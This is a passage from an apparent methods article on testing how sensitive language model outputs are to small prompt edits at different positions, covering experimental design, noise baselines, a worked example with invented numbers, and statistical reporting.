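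The two edits differ in position as well as in kind. The template ends with "Answer:", so adding a second colon changes the end of the prompt, while putting "Answer" in capitals changes the word before the colon. Some tokenisers also have a single token for a double colon, so the edit replaces a token instead of adding one, and a word in capitals can split into more tokens than the original. A cleaner test would make both kinds of edit at the same distance from the end of the prompt and count the prompt's tokens before and after editing.

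### Index, distance and length

To separate an edit's index (its position counted from the start) from its distance from the end, the tester needs prompts of at least two lengths. Take a 100-token prompt with an edit at index 50, and lengthen it by adding 100 tokens of text either before the edit or after it:

| Prompt | Length | Index | Distance from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 100 | 50 | 50 |
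| B: text added before the edit | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| C: text added after the edit | 200 | 50 | 150 |

If only distance matters, the edit shifts the output equally in A and B. If only the index matters, the shift is equal in A and C. If the edit is simply diluted by the amount of other text, as the continuity theorem suggests for very long prompts, the shift is equal in B and C.

Length is the sum of index and distance, so changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others. If all three prompts give different shifts, more than one factor affects the output, and separating the factors requires testing more lengths and making an assumption about the shape of the curves. Xiang's experiments compare only prompts like A and C, so distance and length increase together.

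*Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), a study of how models understand code in long contexts, uses a layout that would also work for testing edits. It surrounds a target function with 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated pieces of code and puts the target at 11 equally spaced places in each context. If the places run from the very start to the very end, a target with eight pieces after it appears at three of the lengths: 60% of the way in with 20 pieces, 80% with 40 and 90% with 80. The study measures accuracy rather than the effect of an edit, and expresses it relative to each model's best result at that length. This makes it easy to compare how accuracy varies with position, but doing the same with edits would be a mistake because it would remove any overall effect of length, including dilution.

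Distances should grow by a constant factor rather than a constant step, because influence falls quickly near the end of the prompt and slowly further back. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) uses distances that double from 1 to 1,024 tokens. It also leaves out every document too short for the longest distance. Otherwise, the results at the longest distances would come only from long documents, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

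The padding is never completely neutral. The meaningless tokens described above improved accuracy when placed between the system prompt and the question. Qin and colleagues found that adding even one worked example made every model they tested less sensitive to template changes, so worked examples make poor padding. With any padding, the tester should compare the edited long prompt with the unedited long prompt, never with the short one.

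### A random control at the same position

An edit found by search usually changes the output more than a random one, so a test that uses searched edits in one place and random edits in another can't separate the effect of position from the effect of searching. To avoid this problem, Chan and colleagues chose token positions at random. At each position, they used gradients to list 50 promising replacements and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. They also made a control version of each edit, with a random token at the same position.

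Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, which is higher when the model finds the text harder to predict. For the smallest GPT-2, the results were:

| | Unedited | Random token | Searched token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, up to 5% of tokens replaced | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| Loss, up to 30% replaced | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| Difference in generated text, up to 5% replaced | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
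| Difference in generated text, up to 30% replaced | 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

At both rates, searched tokens raised the loss about one and a half times as much as random tokens did. The direction was the same on both measures in all six models tested (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). Since the two edits are always at the same positions, the gap must come from the choice of token.

Chan and colleagues pooled all positions, so their results don't show how the effect varies with distance. A tester could plot this by recording the gap at each distance, with two changes to the design. First, positions where the search found no replacement that raised the loss should count as zero effect. Those positions have no control in the original study, but dropping them would make insensitive places look more sensitive than they are. Second, the tester should measure the prediction that follows the prompt,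 not the loss averaged over the whole text. Averaging tends to give early edits larger effects because they have more later tokens to disturb.

### First token, final answer or whole response

The choice of outcome can change the shape of the curve. The first answer token is the cleanest option because its distance from the edit is exactly what the tester chose, and its full probability distribution is available. But unless the model answers with a single letter or word, the first token may be something like "The", which reveals little about the answer. Users usually care about the final answer. Comparing whole responses detects every change, including harmless changes of wording.

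As a model writes its response, every prompt token gets farther from the token being generated. Tokens 20 and 180 places from the end of a prompt are 520 and 680 places back after the model has written 500 tokens. Under the power law described earlier, with an exponent of 0.85, the later token starts with about six times the influence of the earlier one, but has only about 1.3 times as much after those 500 tokens. If only direct influence mattered, curves of effect against position would be nearly flat for long responses.

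Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured direct influence by holding the response fixed. Llama 3.1 8B wrote poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. The researchers then fed the same poems back to the model under a different prompt and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. When the new prompt also asked for a poem, in other words, the average change was 0.010. When it asked the model to rate the poem, the average was 0.034, and between the 10th and the 100th token it followed

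$$0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016,$$

where $x$ is the token's place in the poem. The main term halves every 84 tokens or so. In two of the five models they tested, however, the effect of the rating prompt stayed clearly larger than that of the reworded request through all 100 tokens, so some of the influence may last much longer.

When the model generates its own response, the first token changed by the edit becomes part of the input, right before the next prediction. The responses to the original and edited prompts can then keep moving apart while the effect of the edit itself fades. An early edit can therefore matter for a long response even if its direct influence is small.

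Jiang and colleagues followed this process in mathematics questions, comparing Qwen 3.5 4B's responses before and after they suppressed an influential but apparently irrelevant prompt word. In 54.7% of cases the first difference was an ordinary word, and in the rest it was a number, a name or a logical word. The reasoning changed substantively in 29.4% of cases and the final answer in 23.0%. Of the answers, 13.5% went from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong, which leaves about 5% that presumably went from one wrong answer to another. The net gain in accuracy therefore reflects less than half of the changed answers. (The suppressed words weren't typical, since the method picks influential ones.)

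Two other papers from 2026 suggest that small changes can have lasting effects. In *Chaos in reason*, tiny perturbations made a small reasoning model's outputs drift apart, both in its internal vectors and in the meaning of its sentences, even though the model always chose the most likely token. The perturbations were chosen to be large enough to have a measurable effect, so the result shows that such drift happens but not how often. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* tested a short cue at the start of a response and measured how closely the model's internal states resembled those for written-out reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The resemblance was 0.92 at the cue, against 0.59 without it, and was still 0.71 against 0.64 after 1,016 tokens. The same kind of cue had a clear effect at the second paragraph of the response but no measurable effect at the fourth.

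A model's final answer doesn't always agree with the reasoning before it. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports that models often changed their answers after negligible edits to the question but kept them after strong edits to their own written reasoning. In one example, the edited reasoning described a star as getting hotter instead of cooler, and the model still gave the answer that depended on cooling. Two responses can therefore diverge early and still reach the same answer, so a tester comparing long responses should record both the first token that differs and the final answer.

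### How much changes without any edit

Long responses can also differ between runs of the same prompt. Most chat systems pick tokens partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should make its output repeatable, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely.

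*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measured the effect of rounding using a common technique for speeding up generation, in which the model checks several proposed tokens at once. Checking four tokens at a time instead of one should not change the output, but 32% of 150 responses had changed by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th (95% interval 52% to 67.5%). If a tester found that 65% of edited prompts gave a different text by the 128th token, rounding could explain almost all of those changes.

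The problem is worse when a model acts over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of models that use tools to fix software. For Qwen3 32B, two runs first differed at a median of token 9 with the default temperature and token 32 with a temperature of zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a small difference in the reasoning at token 94 led to opposite outcomes. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that outputs also diverged when different programs ran the model, and diverged much earlier on difficult questions.

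A tester should keep the software, hardware and batch size fixed, run each unedited prompt at least twice, and report how often the outcome changes. That rate is the baseline for edits at every position. It must be measured on the same prompts that are edited, because it depends on how hard the prompts are. At temperatures above zero, each version of a prompt needs several runs. If only the first output token matters, comparing the two versions' probability distributions directly is better, since rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first but barely change the probabilities.

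### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a tester has 200 prompts of 200 tokens each and divides every prompt into five equal parts. The tester makes five edited copies of each prompt, replacing one random token in a different part each time, and counts how many of the 1,000 copies change the final answer.

| Part | Distance from the end | Changed answers (of 200) | Flip rate | Standard error |
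|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160–199 | 4 | 2% | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 120–159 | 4 | 2% | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 80–119 | 6 | 3% | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 40–79 | 10 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 0–39 | 36 | 18% | 2.7 points |

The first tester gets an average flip rate of 6%. A second tester, who edits only the last part of the same prompts, gets 18%, so the same model looks three times as fragile. A third, who edits only the first part, gets 2%. If the three had tested different models, they would probably have concluded that one was nine times as robust as another.

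The standard errors come from the usual formula for a proportion,

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

with $n = 200$. They show that the last part really does differ from the others, but that the apparent rise from part 1 to part 4 could be chance. The difference there is 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. If rerunning the unedited prompts changed 1% of the answers, the first three parts would also be hard to tell apart from the noise.

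The last part includes the final token, which a random choice among 40 tokens selects in about 5 of the 200 prompts. Even if all 5 edits changed the answer, they would account for 2.5 of the 18 points.

Using $n = 1{,}000$ in the formula for the average over all five parts could understate the standard error, because there are only 200 prompts and some may flip easily wherever the edit is. The formula gives 0.75 points. If the flips overlap as much as possible, so that the 4 prompts that flip in part 1 also flip in every other part, and all 10 that flip in part 4 also flip in part 5, the standard error is 1.2 points.

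Resampling by prompt handles this without assuming anything about the overlap. The tester draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all five results for each, and recalculates the whole curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the recalculated values gives the uncertainty. Marklová and colleagues resampled whole poems in this way 10,000 times. Drawing from the 1,000 edited prompts individually would treat edits to the same prompt as independent, which usually makes the average look too precise.

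A finer curve brings another problem. If a tester compares ten distances with a baseline and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

if the comparisons are independent. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.5% for each, the overall risk is back to about 5%.

If each random edit has a 5% chance of changing an answer, trying ten of them will change it at least once in about 40% of prompts. The real figure is probably lower, because edits to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. So if a tester tries ten edits at the end of each prompt but only one in the middle, and counts a success whenever any edit changes the answer, the end can look eight times as sensitive even if position makes no difference.

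### What to report

The main result should be a curve of output shift against the edit's distance from the end of the prompt, with an uncertainty range at each point, a separate value for the final token, and the rate of change for unedited prompts as a baseline. Replacements, insertions and deletions need separate curves. Edits that change the correct answer should also be plotted separately from those that don't, since a high flip rate is good when the correct answer changes and bad when it doesn't. If the prompts vary in length, each range of lengths should have its own curve.

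Readers will also want a single number, which depends on where the edits are, so the tester should state the distribution of positions used to calculate it. In the worked example, the average is 6% if edits are equally likely in all five parts. It is 12% if 60% of real typing errors fall in the last part and 10% in each of the others, as might happen when users type only the final question and the rest is a fixed document. Both numbers are correct, and a reader can use the curve to calculate the average for any other distribution.

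The third result is the flip rate at the worst position, which matters when someone might choose the edit deliberately or when a single failure would be serious. It is meaningful only if every position was searched with the same number of candidates, the same number of tokens changed and the same stopping rule. In GPT-2, with up to 30% of tokens replaced, the edits Chan and colleagues found by search gave a loss of 8.91 with one candidate at each position and 11.65 with 100, so unequal search effort alone could produce a large difference between positions.

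If a tester uses the same prompts to find the worst position and to measure its flip rate, the measured rate will be too high on average. Suppose the true flip rate is 6% in all five parts of the prompt. With 200 prompts, the highest of the five measured rates will be about 8% on average, by chance. The tester can remove this bias by using half of the prompts to find the worst position and the other half to measure its flip rate, but this makes the standard error larger.
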